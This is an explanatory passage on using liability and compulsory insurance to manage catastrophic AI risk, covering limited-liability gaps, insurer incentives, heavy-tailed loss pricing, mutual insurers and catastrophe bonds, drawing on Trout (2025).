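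Making companies pay for the harm they cause would give them a reason to prevent it without anyone having to set a threshold. This works poorly for the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $20 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of doing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $20 million. It would refuse to spend $100 million a year to remove the risk, even though doing so would save society ten times as much on average.

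Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap. If the company had to carry $200 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $200 million a year, and the safety measure would pay for itself, provided the insurer lowered the premium in response. But insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for the accident. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when insurers do enough to offset this effect, for instance by inspecting their customers, setting safety standards and charging risky companies more.

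Insurers don't always make that effort. Some have set prices too low to win customers, or have checked only that a company met formal requirements. Trout therefore favours requiring insurance only for catastrophes, not for every AI risk. He wants the requirement to lead the few largest developers to share a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. An insurer without competitors has no reason to undercut anyone, and it would benefit fully from any safety research it paid for. Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through insurance companies they own, since the developers would then still bear the risk.

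The insurer would still have to set a price. A policy limit makes the expected payout finite even if the tail index α is 1 or less, but its size still depends heavily on α. Suppose that AI accidents costing more than $1 billion happen once a century on average, and that a policy pays for the part of each loss between $1 billion and $100 billion. The expected payout is about $10 million a year if α is 2, $46 million if α is 1 and $180 million if α is 0.5. The insurer could not learn which price was right from a century without such an accident.

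Because AI changes faster than loss records accumulate, Trout and colleagues want insurers to base prices partly on tests of how an AI system performs, much as some cyber insurers rely on simulated attacks. They believe that cover worth billions of dollars could be available by 2030 if the industry shares data and agrees on standards. Today, most policies that might cover losses from AI don't mention it, and some insurers have begun to exclude those losses.

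For the most extreme risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, they don't expect the ordinary insurance market to be enough. They propose a mutual insurer for AI developers, government guarantees and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. They warn that insurers might withdraw suddenly after a first disaster. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of September 11, and the lack of cover held up construction and grounded aircraft. In their worst case, an AI disaster that does about $100 billion in direct damage leads to several trillion dollars in lost economic output.

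A mutual insurer would have trouble spreading this risk. It would have only a few members, and if they all relied on similar models and safeguards, a flaw in one company's system might well exist in the others'. Insurance also gives no one a reason to prevent losses above the policy limit. An insurer that owes at most $100 billion would pay the same for a $10 trillion disaster as for a $100 billion one.
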